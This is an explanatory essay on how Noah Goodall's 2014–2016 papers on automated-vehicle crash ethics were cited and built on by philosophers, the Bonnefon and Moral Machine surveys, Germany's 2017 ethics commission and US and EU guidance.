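# The influence of Noah Goodall's papers on the ethics of automated vehicles

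## What Goodall argued in 2014 and how often the papers are cited

In an automated vehicle, a computer does the driving for at least part of a trip. The vehicle's designers must decide in advance how it behaves in traffic, including when a collision is likely or certain. The part of the software that chooses among manoeuvres at such a moment, called the crash algorithm, may spare one person by endangering another. The ethics of automated vehicles is the study of what those choices should be and who should make them. Noah Goodall, a transportation engineer, wrote several of the field's early papers.

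Goodall is a senior research scientist at the Virginia Transportation Research Council (VTRC). His VTRC staff page, *Noah J. Goodall, Ph.D., P.E*, lists three civil engineering degrees from the University of Virginia, and traffic operations comes first among his research interests.

Goodall's four most cited papers on ethics appeared between 2014 and 2016. He made the basic argument in "Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes" (2014), published in *Transportation Research Record*, the journal of the US Transportation Research Board. He answered nine objections to that argument in "Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles" (2014), a chapter of the Springer volume *Road Vehicle Automation*. "Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?" (2016) appeared in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. "Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management" (2016), in the journal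 *Applied Artificial Intelligence*, recast the subject as a matter of managing risk.

### Crashes that no software can prevent

In the first 2014 paper, Goodall argues that automated vehicles will crash, that some of the decisions they make before a crash are moral ones, and that there is no obvious way to write human morals into software.

For the first claim, Goodall assumes that the vehicle has near-perfect sensors and never malfunctions, to rule out the objection that better engineering will remove the ethical question. He then borrows a concept from robotics, the "inevitable collision state", which Fraichard and Asama defined in 2004 as a state from which every future path of a robot ends in a collision. A robot can check its planned path and avoid such states if it has complete information about how everything around it will move. A vehicle on a public road has no such information about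 pedestrians, deer or human drivers. It can only model what they will probably do and avoid positions that look risky under the model. When one of them does something improbable, a crash may become unavoidable, meaning that every manoeuvre open to the vehicle ends in some collision.

Goodall's simplest example is an automated vehicle waiting at a traffic signal, with other cars queued on every side, when a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. The vehicle may detect the truck but have no room to move out of its way.

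In the second paper, Goodall uses the example of the "flying pass" to show why an automated vehicle can't simply drive more cautiously. In a flying pass, a driver approaches a stopped queue at speed and moves into an empty turn lane at the last moment. To a sensor, this looks the same as an imminent rear-end crash. A vehicle that swerved to avoid every such driver would do so several times a day, which is itself dangerous. Crashes would continue even if every car were automated, because some involve animals, pedestrians or cyclists. In the United States in 2000, wildlife was involved in 256,000 crashes, pedestrians in 73,000 and cyclists in 51,000.

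In the first paper, Goodall also uses a statistical argument from the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith. American vehicles in 2009 travelled about 160,000 miles per crash involvement. If crashes occur at random at that rate, an average driver has about a 1% chance of covering 725,000 miles without one. An automated vehicle would therefore have to drive that far, unaided and without a crash, before anyone could say with 99% confidence that it crashed less often than people do. For fatal crashes, the distance is 300 million miles. Google's test cars had covered 435,000 miles by April 2013, with test drivers ready to step in. Goodall's main argument does not depend on the state of the technology in 2013, because a vehicle much safer than any human would still encounter the truck at the traffic signal.

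### Why the decision falls to a programmer

Goodall doubted that drivers could be relied on to take over in an emergency, as the makers of partly automated vehicles expected them to. In a test-track experiment he cites, a quarter of the participants read while the car steered itself. American highway designers allow a driver 7 to 14 seconds to perceive an unusual situation and react to it at 100 km/h, and many crashes give less warning. So the computer will often be controlling the car when it crashes.

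A human driver improvises under stress, but a programmer writes an automated vehicle's crash algorithm months or years before the crash, with time to think. This is not difficult when the vehicle can avoid a collision, since it takes the safest path. But when someone may be hurt whatever the vehicle does, the code contains somebody's judgement about how much each person's injury counts.

Goodall shows this with a case adapted from Gary Marcus's 2012 *New Yorker* blog post "Moral Machines". An automated vehicle is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The vehicle can swerve off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash but involves only its own occupants. It can hit the bus head-on, which would be a moderate crash. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which works only if the bus corrects its course, and this is unlikely because the bus has drifted so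 far. If the vehicle fails to get past, the two collide off-centre, which tends to injure people more than a full frontal impact.

He suggests that the vehicle could compare the three with what he calls a primitive formula:

f(X) = Σ s(x)P(x|X)

X is the set of outcomes that one manoeuvre might have, s(x) is the severity of outcome x, and P(x|X) is the probability of that outcome if the vehicle chooses the manoeuvre. Multiplying each outcome's severity by its probability and adding the results gives the expected harm, and the vehicle takes the manoeuvre with the lowest total. Goodall puts no numbers on the bridge case, so the severities in this table are invented. The first column of scores covers harm to the car's occupants only. The second adds 40 to the score for every collision with the bus, to account for harm to its passengers.

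| Manoeuvre | What happens | Occupants only | Bus passengers included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the bridge | Severe crash, certain | 80 | 80 |
| Hit the bus | Moderate crash, certain | 50 | 50 + 40 = 90 |
| Squeeze past | Severe crash with probability 0.9, otherwise none | 0.9 × 90 = 81 | 0.9 × 130 = 117 |

The vehicle hits the bus under the first set of scores and drives off the bridge under the second. The threshold is an allowance of 30 for the bus passengers, above which the vehicle takes its own occupants off the bridge.

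The result also depends on the probabilities. If the chance of a failed squeeze were 0.5 instead of 0.9, squeezing past would score 45 in the first column and become the preferred option. Better sensors and crash data could help to estimate that chance, but they can't establish whether the passengers should count for 20 or for 40. Goodall similarly calls the outcomes and probabilities the technically hardest part of the formula and the severity function s the morally hardest. He also wants the vehicle's decisions to take into account how uncertain its estimates are, but the formula has no separate term for that.

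### Rules and damage totals

Goodall's third claim is that nobody knows how to fill in s or do without it. Engineers have two obvious candidates, but Goodall rejects each as a complete system.

One is deontology, the view that rules or duties require some acts and forbid others, whatever the results. Computers are good at following rules. Goodall's test case is the set of robot laws that Isaac Asimov devised for his science fiction, largely to show how such laws go wrong. The first law says that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Taken literally, it would stop a vehicle from braking hard to avoid a collision, because hard braking can give the occupants whiplash. It might also stop the vehicle from ever leaving the driveway, since entering traffic always carries some risk. Programmers could add exceptions, but new cases would keep arising,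 and each exception needs somebody with the authority to say what is right. The right choice in the bridge case might depend on whether the bus is empty or carries three children, and moral philosophers have no agreed answer. Asimov's laws are an easy target, and Goodall's objection applies more to relying on rules alone than to using some rules, several of which he keeps in his own proposal.

The other candidate is consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. Its best-known form is utilitarianism. For a vehicle this means minimising total damage. If the software measures damage in money, it will steer towards the cheaper of two cars. If injury is likely, it will steer towards the car with the better safety rating, or the motorcyclist with the helmet, so people who paid for protection are more likely to be hit. Another problem is deciding what information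 the vehicle should use. Goodall quotes crash statistics from the safety researcher Leonard Evans, which show that when two similar cars collide, a woman is 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age, and a 70-year-old driver is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. A vehicle with facial recognition could use those figures to reduce the expected number of deaths. Goodall thinks many people would find this disturbing. He is probably right, though he offers no survey evidence, and people's discomfort with a practice does not by itself prove it wrong.

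Goodall expects that automated vehicles will need a mixture of ethical theories. His model is radiation protection, which the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes as requiring that a practice be justified, that total exposure be kept as low as is reasonable, and that no individual's dose exceed a set limit.

### The three phases

Another approach, from machine ethics (the study of how to make machines that act morally in situations new to them), was to let the software learn. A neural network finds patterns in examples and needs no written rules. Carnegie Mellon's ALVINN, an early automated vehicle, had learned to steer from two minutes of human driving. Goodall saw two problems with using this approach for ethics. First, a network ought to learn what people believe is right, but one that copies drivers learns what they do, which may include pushing a neighbouring car into oncoming traffic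 to save themselves. Second, nobody can tell why a trained network makes its decisions. A manufacturer with a commercial motive to favour its own customers could hide that preference in the network, and it would show up only in long-run crash statistics.

His proposal therefore introduces learning in stages:

1. Developers, lawyers, transportation engineers and ethicists agree on public rules, for example that injury is preferable to death, that property damage is preferable to injury, and that vulnerable road users come first. A separate safety metric breaks ties. Where the rules conflict or run out, the vehicle brakes and evades.
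2. A neural network learns from simulations and from recordings of real crashes and near-crashes, which people have scored as more or less ethical without the time pressure of an actual crash. The rules from the first phase stay in force as limits on what the network may do.
3. The software explains its decisions in natural language, so that engineers can find out why a vehicle behaved as it did and correct it.

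Goodall thought the first phase was feasible with 2014 technology, but it does little to resolve the bridge example. All three manoeuvres threaten injury, so ranking death, injury and property damage may not distinguish between them. The choice would then depend on the safety metric, which is the same as s. Goodall suggests starting from the value-of-life estimates that doctors use in decisions such as who receives an organ transplant. The first phase also aims to minimise overall damage, although he had just called the results of that aim unfair. The proposal adds a procedure in which a mixed group of experts sets the values openly, instead of carmakers setting them privately.

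Goodall reviewed some attempts from other fields to calibrate such values in practice. A program called Jeremy scored actions by multiplying the intensity, duration and probability of their effects, much like the formula above. The US Army paid for a model called the Metric of Evil, which adds up the evil of each consequence of a battlefield action. Its developers had experts rate test cases, then adjusted the weights until the model's results matched the experts' ratings. Goodall took this as a sign that computers can handle some ethical problems, but called the field immature and singled out uncertainty as something it still had to deal with.

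### The objections he expected

The second paper lists nine criticisms of research on the ethics of automated vehicles. One is that crashes with hard ethical choices almost never happen. Critics who say this usually have in mind the trolley problem, a thought experiment introduced by the philosopher Philippa Foot in 1967, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. A crash dilemma is the same puzzle rewritten for an automated vehicle, with few options and certain outcomes. Goodall replies that ethics is involved wherever there is risk, and all driving involves risk. He adds that the trolley problem is, if anything, too simple, since it has a single decision and known consequences, while in driving even what the vehicle's sensors are detecting is uncertain. This is a good reply, but it defends the study of everyday risk, while the first paper's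 argument gets most of its force from rare, violent crashes.

A related criticism is that human drivers seldom make ethical decisions, so machines should not have to either. Goodall answers that drivers often make them without noticing. A driver who crosses the centre line to give a cyclist more room moves risk from one person to another. And because Americans drive 4.8 trillion kilometres a year, even unusual situations will occur regularly.

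Goodall also answers the objection that a vehicle need only obey the law, using an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin. A branch blocks the lane and the road is otherwise clear. A reasonable driver would cross the double yellow line to get around it, but a vehicle that follows the law to the letter would wait until somebody removed the branch. Goodall concedes that a body of law complete enough, and precise enough for a computer to apply, would solve the problem, but he thinks existing law is far from that.

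The ninth criticism is the one he calls perhaps the strongest. If automation will save lives, then anything that delays it costs lives, and that includes research into ethics. Goodall has several answers:

- A fall in total deaths can hide a transfer of risk. If fewer car occupants die but more cyclists do, society may not accept the bargain.
- People do not judge risks by body count alone. They fear a nuclear meltdown far more than a car crash, and they may refuse a technology that is safer on average but frightening in particular ways. Vehicles that behave acceptably would earn the public trust that automation needs.
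- The safety benefits were still speculative in 2014, for want of test mileage.

The last of these answers was bound to weaken as automated vehicles drove more miles. The point about trust is the most useful against this critic, because on this view attention to ethics helps to save lives, which is the critic's own goal. Neither the answers nor the critic's objection includes an estimate of how much delay ethics research would cause, so the objection is hard to weigh.

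### Citation counts

In Exaly's *Noah J Goodall* (2024), a citation profile dated 1 February 2024, the first 2014 paper has 199 citations, the second has 110, the *IEEE Spectrum* article has 100 and the 2016 risk paper has 88. Together they account for 497 of the 916 citations to all his work, or a little over half. His most cited paper, with 203, is about traffic signals that respond to data from connected vehicles.

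In *Mind the Gap*, a bibliometric study, Mora, Wu and Panori (2020) collected 18,153 publications on automated vehicles from 1970 to 2019, linked 6,970 of them by their citations to one another, and used an algorithm to sort the network into 13 clusters. Most of the clusters are about engineering problems such as motion planning and lane detection, but one combines human-computer interaction with ethical dilemmas. In describing that cluster, they credit Goodall (2014) and a 2015 chapter by Lin, who had reviewed drafts of Goodall's first paper, with the points that crashes will happen even in ideal conditions and that some of the decisions before them are moral. They cite Goodall again for the difficulty of encoding morality. They therefore cite him for the three claims his first paper makes.

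The study's search terms were variants of "autonomous", "driverless" and "self-driving", but Goodall writes "automated". The first paper qualifies because its abstract mentions Google's self-driving cars. The second has none of the terms in its title or abstract, so the search could have found it only through its keywords. Any count depends on what the database covers and how it is searched.

Even a complete citation count would measure only how often a paper is mentioned. Some authors build on its argument, some dispute it, and some list it with several others just to show that a literature exists. The two 2014 papers cite each other, which adds one to each total without showing influence on anyone else. A count also can't settle who deserves credit for an idea that several people were writing about at once. In *Risk Management*, slides for a talk at the University of Southampton, Goodall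 (2017) placed his own first paper third in a list of crash dilemmas, after Marcus's 2012 post and a 2013 *New Yorker* article by Burkhard Bilger. An author who cites Goodall for the moral choice in an unavoidable crash may well have first read about it in a magazine.

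## How philosophers and psychologists used the unavoidable crash

Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, and Goodall used examples from each other's work. Lin reviewed drafts of the first 2014 paper. In the second, Goodall cited Lin for the example of the fallen branch and for the point that a drop in total deaths can hide a transfer of risk. In a 2015 chapter on why automated cars need ethics, Lin cited Goodall's papers and a radio interview for two thought experiments. In one, a car has to hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. In the other, a stopped car dodges a rear-end collision, exposing the children crossing in front of it.

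Lin also cites his own articles or lectures for both cases. Since he had seen Goodall's drafts, the citations can't show who thought of the motorcyclists first.

### The two motorcyclists

In his first paper, Goodall used the helmet case to show that software that minimises damage can be unfair, since it would hit the rider wearing a helmet, who is better protected. In his second, he added that the same group would bear the harm every time. Lin agreed, and worried that if people learn automated cars are programmed this way, some riders may stop wearing helmets and some car buyers may avoid safer cars such as Volvos.

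Some people would rather hit the rider without the helmet because that rider is being reckless. Lin replies that this choice also depends on something other than the amount of harm, which is the point of the example.

A consequentialist has a better reply, which is to count the effect on helmet use. Crash software runs in every car, so the results of a crash policy include what riders do once they know about it. Gurney (2016), in *Crashing into the Unknown*, an article in the *Albany Law Review*, cites US government figures that a helmet cuts a rider's risk of death by at least 22%. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5,000 crashes a year would each kill a rider without a helmet, and that in five other cases an automated car has to hit either a rider with a helmet or one without. Always hitting the rider with the helmet prevents about one death (5 × 0.22 = 1.1). But if this policy leads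 one rider in a hundred to give up helmets, 50 of the 5,000 crashes now involve someone who would otherwise have worn one, and 11 more people die (50 × 0.22 = 11). The policy does more harm than good once more than one rider in a thousand reacts this way, so a consequentialist who did this calculation would program the cars to ignore helmets.

The reply works only if riders respond by giving up their helmets, and a sensible rider would not. With these numbers, a helmet makes its wearer the car's target in about one crash in a thousand and protects the wearer in the rest. If riders work that out, or never learn how the software chooses, nobody gives up a helmet, and the calculation again favours hitting the rider who wears one. Goodall's complaint about fairness still stands. A consequentialist could count unfairness as a harm and add it to the severity score, but crash data can't show how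 much to add.

So the helmet case is a sound objection to software that counts only the injuries and repair bills from the immediate crash. It does not refute consequentialism in general, although Goodall's first paper treats such software and consequentialism as much the same thing.

### The car that moves out of the way

Goodall (2014) worked out the case of the stopped car in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, a paper for a transport conference in Detroit. He began with a crash from Bilger's *New Yorker* article, in which a distracted driver ran into a stopped car at 30 miles per hour. In Goodall's version, the stopped car is automated, detects the driver coming up behind, and moves into the free lane beside it. But a pedestrian is on the crosswalk ahead. Even if the driver now brakes, a car at that speed needs 40 feet to stop on a dry road, and it may hit the pedestrian. If the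 automated car had stayed where it was, it might have absorbed much of the impact, and people are far safer inside a modern car than outside one.

American common law would probably not require the car to help, because a bystander has no general duty to rescue a stranger. The exceptions include lifeguards, parents of the victim and people who caused the danger. Many countries in Europe and Latin America, however, penalise people who fail to help.

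Goodall finds no clear answer in ethical theory either. A utilitarian car would stay put even if the collision left its passenger quadriplegic, because the alternative is a death. He thinks most people would reject that, since the passenger did nothing wrong. A deontologist might say the car has a duty to help up to some level of risk to its passenger, but nobody has defined that level, and a programmer would need a number. Goodall also asks whether an empty car should behave differently, and whether a car already in the next lane should pull across to block the distracted driver.

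Lin made the case easier to judge by replacing the pedestrian with a group of children, at least two of whom die, and limiting the passenger's risk to a minor injury such as whiplash. Goodall asked whether the car must render aid, whereas Lin described the car as killing the children by removing an obstruction that protected them, just as you would kill a man by taking away the shield he was holding against gunfire.

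The comparison with the shield is doubtful, because the man has a claim to his shield, but the children had no such claim to the passenger's car. Someone who steps out of the line of fire is not usually considered the killer of whoever was standing behind them. The difference matters to a programmer because Lin describes the software as killing people, while Goodall describes it as failing to help them, which American law mostly permits.

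### Asimov's laws in a law review

Gurney, then a law clerk to a US federal judge, opens his article with Asimov's three laws of robotics, putting "autonomous vehicle" where Asimov wrote "robot". In his first footnote, he writes that Goodall was, to his knowledge, the first to make that substitution. The credit is narrow, because in another footnote he cites Raul Rojas of the Free University of Berlin, who proposed four laws for robotic cars by adding obedience to traffic rules to Asimov's three.

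Gurney got more out of Goodall's cases than out of the wording. The article works through six dilemmas, and two of them develop examples that Goodall and Lin had used. One is the pair of motorcyclists. In the other, an automated car's brakes fail at a junction and it must hit either a 2015 Mercedes saloon or a 2011 Jeep. Goodall's damage-minimising car would hit whichever has the better safety rating, but Gurney looked up the ratings and found that the instruction is less clear than that:

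- The Mercedes has the better rating, so on that basis the car hits the Mercedes.
- The Jeep is the larger vehicle and may withstand the impact better, so a car that goes by size hits the Jeep.
- The Jeep is also much cheaper to repair.
- A car that wants to protect its own occupants hits the Mercedes, because it is smaller.

This illustrates Goodall's point about the severity function, that a car cannot be programmed to minimise damage until somebody has decided which damage counts.

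Gurney also discusses the Tunnel Problem, devised by Jason Millar. A child trips and falls in front of a narrow tunnel, and the car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. When the website Robohub polled its readers in June 2014, 64% said that the car should hit the child, though a poll of a robotics website's readers is weak evidence of what car buyers want. Gurney expected the market to push manufacturers to protect passengers, since a company that would sacrifice its customers would lose them to one that would not. Goodall had raised the same worry in his first paper, when he asked who would buy a car that might protect a stranger at the risk of the buyer's own family.

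### What people approve of and what they would buy

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan surveyed the public on Goodall's question about buyers in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), which *Science* published in 2016. The paper's only citation of Goodall is to his second 2014 paper, for the premise that some crashes will involve unavoidable harm and force difficult ethical decisions. The surveys do not use his formula or his three phases.

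The team ran six online surveys between June and November 2015. They recruited US residents through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and gave each of them 25 cents. They dropped the roughly 10% who failed a simple attention check. Most of the ratings below are on a scale up to 100.

| Study | Participants | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
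| 2 | 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save a single pedestrian? | 23% approved, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy a car that would sacrifice you and a relative to save more people? | Median 19, against 50 for a car that always protects its passengers |
| 4 | 267 | How many of 100 points do you give a car that kills its passenger to save ten? | Median 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars, 33 for your own |
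| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce the sacrifice? | Average below 50 in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | How likely are you to buy an automated car, with and without such a law? | Median 21 with the law, 59 without |

Participants wanted other people to drive cars that minimise deaths, but wanted a car for themselves that protects its passengers. Economists and psychologists call this a social dilemma, in which everybody would be better off if all cooperated, but each person gains by not cooperating. Governments often solve such problems with a law, such as requiring vaccinations for school. But a law requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers when that minimises deaths might deter buyers. Bonnefon and colleagues cite an estimate that automated vehicles could eliminate up to 90% of traffic accidents, whereas the law would matter only in rare crashes. If it deterred enough buyers, the delay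 in adoption could cause more deaths than the law prevented.

The surveys also weaken Goodall's argument that vehicles which behave acceptably would earn the public's trust, because the behaviour that participants called most moral also made them less willing to buy such a vehicle.

The gap between 59 and 21 is large, but both numbers measure stated intentions. Participants gave their ratings just after imagining a crash in which the car could sacrifice them, in some versions with their own child on board. Few buyers will be asked to imagine this at a dealership. Bonnefon and colleagues say that the result reflects opinion at the very start of a public debate and may not last.

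They also say that their scenarios left out uncertainty. Their example is a car that could avoid a motorcycle by swerving into a wall, where the car's passenger is more likely to survive than the rider. In the surveys, every participant knew exactly who would die under each option. This sets every probability in Goodall's formula to 1, leaving only the severity function s. It is reasonable to study s on its own, since Goodall thought it the morally hardest part. But he asked how a vehicle should choose when it can only estimate what will happen, and the surveys asked what people would approve of, or buy, if the vehicle knew.

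In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) had 189 participants steer a car in virtual reality towards one of two lanes with people standing in them. When the choice was between one adult and two, only seven participants hit the two. In other trials, participants could avoid a group only by driving off a cliff. About half were consistently willing to do so even for the fewest people. The choices best fitted a model in which drivers switch to sacrificing themselves once five people are in the way.

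These results show much more generosity than the buying intentions did, but participants were in no danger when they drove off a virtual cliff. Some also said afterwards that the car had seemed too slow to kill anyone. They had apparently judged the risk for themselves, although the experiment treated each choice as one between life and death.

### The Moral Machine

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan then joined a larger team that put the same kind of question to people around the world. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a website, launched in June 2016, where visitors judged 13 crash dilemmas per session. In each dilemma, an automated car's brakes have failed, and the visitor chooses between the outcome of staying on course and the outcome of swerving. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, and Awad and colleagues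 put the number of respondents at 2.3 million.

The dilemmas varied nine factors:

- whether the characters were humans or pets
- how many there were
- their age
- their sex
- their physical fitness
- their social status
- whether they were passengers or pedestrians
- whether the pedestrians were crossing legally
- whether sparing them required the car to swerve

The site combined these factors at random, so the team could estimate the effect of each one separately. They measured each effect as the difference between how often visitors spared characters with a given feature and how often they spared characters with the opposite feature, averaged over everything else in the scenes. For age the difference was 0.49, which means that visitors choosing between young and old characters spared the young roughly three times out of four.

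The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors only weakly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers. Preferences varied by country, and the team sorted 130 countries into three clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in an Eastern cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. It was stronger in a Southern cluster made up largely of Latin America and places with French influence, where visitors also strongly preferred to spare women. In countries with greater economic inequality, visitors were more inclined to spare people of high status.

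Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their visitors were self-selected and do not represent their countries. As in the earlier surveys, the outcomes were certain, and so was each character's identity as a child, an athlete or an executive. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable.

The smaller effects are also hard to read as a wish for unequal treatment, because a visitor who thinks that sex should not matter still has to click on one of the two outcomes. Bigman and Gray (2020) ran several studies with a revised format and concluded in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the trolley-type choice itself had produced the apparent preference for inequality.

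Goodall does not appear among the article's 32 references or the 30 in its supplement, but the article cites the *Science* paper, which cites him. The article also rejects Asimov's laws as a solution, as Goodall had in 2014. But Gurney's footnotes list several other writers who made similar points about the laws, so the similarity is poor evidence of borrowing.

In the 2014 conference paper, Goodall had considered how public opinion of this kind might guide a vehicle. He suggested that the vehicle could choose at random, in the same proportions as people's opinions. With the figure from study 1, it would sacrifice its passenger in about 76% of such crashes. He objected that people may accept things that are morally wrong. For example, survey respondents had put a lower value on the lives of older pedestrians, and a car that used those values would violate the code of ethics of the IEEE, an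 engineers' professional association. Lin's chapter cites Goodall's paper in making the same argument about a car that must hit either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old grandmother.

The Moral Machine, a far larger study, found the same preference for the young. Awad and colleagues do not ask governments to adopt it, and they note that a German ethics commission had already rejected distinctions by age. But they warn that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a strong backlash when an automated vehicle sacrifices a child.

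## What government bodies and engineering courses took from the papers

In 2016, Germany's transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed a commission to write ethical guidelines for automated vehicles. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge at the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. The other 13 members included law professors, philosophers, an auxiliary bishop, managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the president of the German Automobile Club. The transport ministry (BMVI) published the commission's 20 rules in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017).

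### Two entries in a bibliography

The commission's 29-entry bibliography includes Goodall's two 2014 papers (entries 9 and 10) but not his 2016 risk paper. No footnote in the English text cites him, though one cites Lin, at a passage where the commission worries about programmers deciding in advance on a person's death.

A listing like this shows that someone on the commission, or working for it, knew of the papers and thought they belonged in the bibliography, but not who read them or whether they changed any rule. The *Science* paper on which cars people would buy also appears in the bibliography but not in the footnotes.

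The footnotes on dilemmas cite mostly German writing on law and philosophy, which covered much of what the commission could have learned from Goodall. For the trolley problem, the commission cites a 1951 article by the German legal scholar Hans Welzel, published 16 years before Foot's. The philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin spoke to the members about dilemmas in January 2017, and three of the 29 entries are works he wrote with Alexander Hevelke.

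### Where the rules match Goodall's proposals

The introduction to BMVI's report comes close to Goodall's main argument. The commission accepts that engineers can't yet prevent every accident, and concludes that somebody has to make decisions when programming the software. But it attributes these accidents to today's technology and the mixture of vehicles on the road, and does not rule out cars that never crash. Goodall argued that crashes would happen even with near-perfect sensors.

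| Subject | Goodall in 2014 | The commission in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Order of harms | Property damage is preferable to injury, and injury to death | The same order, and the car must also harm an animal if that prevents injury to a person (rule 7) |
| Vulnerable road users | They come first | Cars should pose as little risk to them as possible (rule 5) |
| Age and sex | Many people would find a car that used them disturbing | Strictly prohibited, along with physical or mental constitution (rule 9) |
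| One life or another | Experts agree on values and the software applies them | Nobody can program such a choice beyond ethical dispute (rule 8) |
| Software that learns | It learns from scored crashes, within fixed rules | Cars may learn while driving if this makes them safer and does not undermine the rules (rule 18) |
| Openness | A mixed group sets the values in public | Developers' guidance should be public, and an independent body should review it (rule 12) |

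The agreement about property is the least informative, because hardly anyone would choose to protect a parked car over a pedestrian. The commission also had doubts about rule 7, since sparing a person by hitting a road tanker could cause an oil spill, and damage to the power grid could black out a city. It adopted the rule anyway because it judged that engineers could already implement it and that it would prevent the most harm in most cases.

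The commission differs from Goodall in Rule 8. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several others has acted unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. A court can judge culpability afterwards, knowing the circumstances, but a programmer would have to decide what the car should do before any crash happened. The commission did not believe that a general rule could replace the judgement of a responsible driver. Goodall also contrasted a driver who improvises with a programmer who has months to think, but he saw the extra time as a reason to choose carefully and write the choice down.

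The difficulty for the commission is that a car's code determines what it does in an unavoidable crash. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who sat on the commission, discussed such a case in the Technical University of Munich interview *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. A child appears on a narrow road between a cliff face and a sharp drop, too close for the car to stop. Lütge answered that programmers can't decide to sacrifice the driver, so the car should brake as hard as it can. That is a sensible instruction, but it is also a programmed choice that leaves the child with most of the risk.

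### The hijacked plane

The commission based its ban on offsetting lives on German constitutional law. Article 1(1) of the Basic Law protects human dignity. In February 2006, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the Aviation Security Act, which would have let the armed forces shoot down a hijacked plane to save people on the ground. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people for others, because this treats them as mere instruments. The commission noted that legal scholars and philosophers dispute the ruling, but it wanted lawmakers to follow it. Lütge also gave dignity as the reason for the ban on using personal traits, under which nobody may program a car to hit the man with the walking frame.

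A strict reading of the ruling seems to forbid a car from hitting one person to spare three. Under rule 9, however, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. When the interviewer asked Lütge, of the Technical University of Munich, about this contradiction, he replied that the plane contains real, identifiable people, whereas programmers write a car's software without knowing who the victims will be. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination. A vaccine harms a few people, but nobody knows beforehand which ones, and it lowers the risk for everybody, including those few.

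This argument holds only if the programming reduces every road user's risk equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in ten crashes a year a car must kill either one person or three. Cars that choose at random kill 20 people a year on average, and cars that always spare the larger group kill ten. If everyone is equally likely to be in the smaller or the larger group, everyone's risk halves and the condition is met.

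But suppose the person alone is always a cyclist and the three are always pedestrians. Random choice then kills five cyclists and 15 pedestrians, while sparing the larger group kills ten cyclists and no pedestrians. Sparing the larger group still halves total deaths, but it doubles the risk to cyclists, so the comparison with vaccination no longer justifies the programming.

Goodall had warned in 2014 that a fall in total deaths can hide a transfer of risk like this one. The commission's condition addresses that problem, and it would probably also protect his helmeted motorcyclist, since a car that always hits the better-protected rider adds to that rider's risk. However, the commission discusses neither case, and a helmet is not one of the personal traits in rule 9. Lütge's own remarks could support the opposite conclusion. He wanted cars to consider the severity of injuries, so that a car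 would not kill one person when it could merely graze several. A car that considered only severity would hit the rider with the helmet.

The commission limited its own argument. It classed every killing by an automated vehicle as wrong and rejected the inference that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It also held that no one may impose on a car's occupants a duty to die for others. This excludes one result of Goodall's bridge example, in which the car drives over the edge if it gives enough weight to the bus passengers.

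The members could not agree about crashes in which several people are already in danger and the only question is how many survive. Saving as many as possible seemed reasonable to them, but they recommended further study. The formula Goodall had proposed was meant to cover such crashes.

The court ruling and the principle of dignity are enough to explain rule 9 without Goodall's papers, and German law on culpability is enough to explain rule 8. The papers may have helped some members see the problem, but the only direct evidence of them in the report is the bibliography.

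### Guidance in the United States and Europe

In September 2016, the month the German commission first met, NHTSA, the US road safety agency, asked developers to consider ethics. In a short passage of its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, the agency pointed out that software can contain an ethical rule even if nobody meant to write one. It wanted developers to make ethical decisions "consciously and intentionally" and to draw on the views of regulators, drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users.

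The policy's main example is a car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle on a road with a double yellow line. Getting past means breaking the law and perhaps meeting oncoming traffic, so the aims of mobility, legality and safety conflict. The example closely resembles the fallen branch Goodall had borrowed from Lin, and his request for openly agreed rules resembles the agency's. But none of the policy's 123 notes cites Goodall, and a double yellow line is an obvious example for anyone who drives in America. According to one note, the passage is meant only to raise the topic.

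A year later, NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (2017) replaced the policy with 12 safety elements, none of them on ethics. The agency said it had removed the elements on ethics, privacy, and registration and certification, according to a statement on OMB.report, a website that collects federal paperwork filings. NHTSA still called privacy and ethics important in the new guidance's first endnote, which directs readers to a web page. In his December 2017 slides, Goodall noted the removal and concluded that any specific ethical standards would now come from industry.

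The clearest official use of Goodall's work is in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), in which an expert group made 20 recommendations for the European Commission. The psychologist who had led the surveys on buying automated cars chaired the group. The report cites Goodall twice, both times for the 2016 risk paper rather than the 2014 ones.

The first citation supports a requirement of justice, that automated vehicles should not put pedestrians, cyclists or any other category of road user at greater risk than conventional driving does. The second accompanies the group's decision to treat dilemmas as a limit case of risk management. In that endnote the group introduces Goodall with the word "compare", which suggests that his idea is similar but not necessarily the source of theirs. Even so, an endnote attached to a particular claim is much better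 evidence of influence than an entry in a bibliography.

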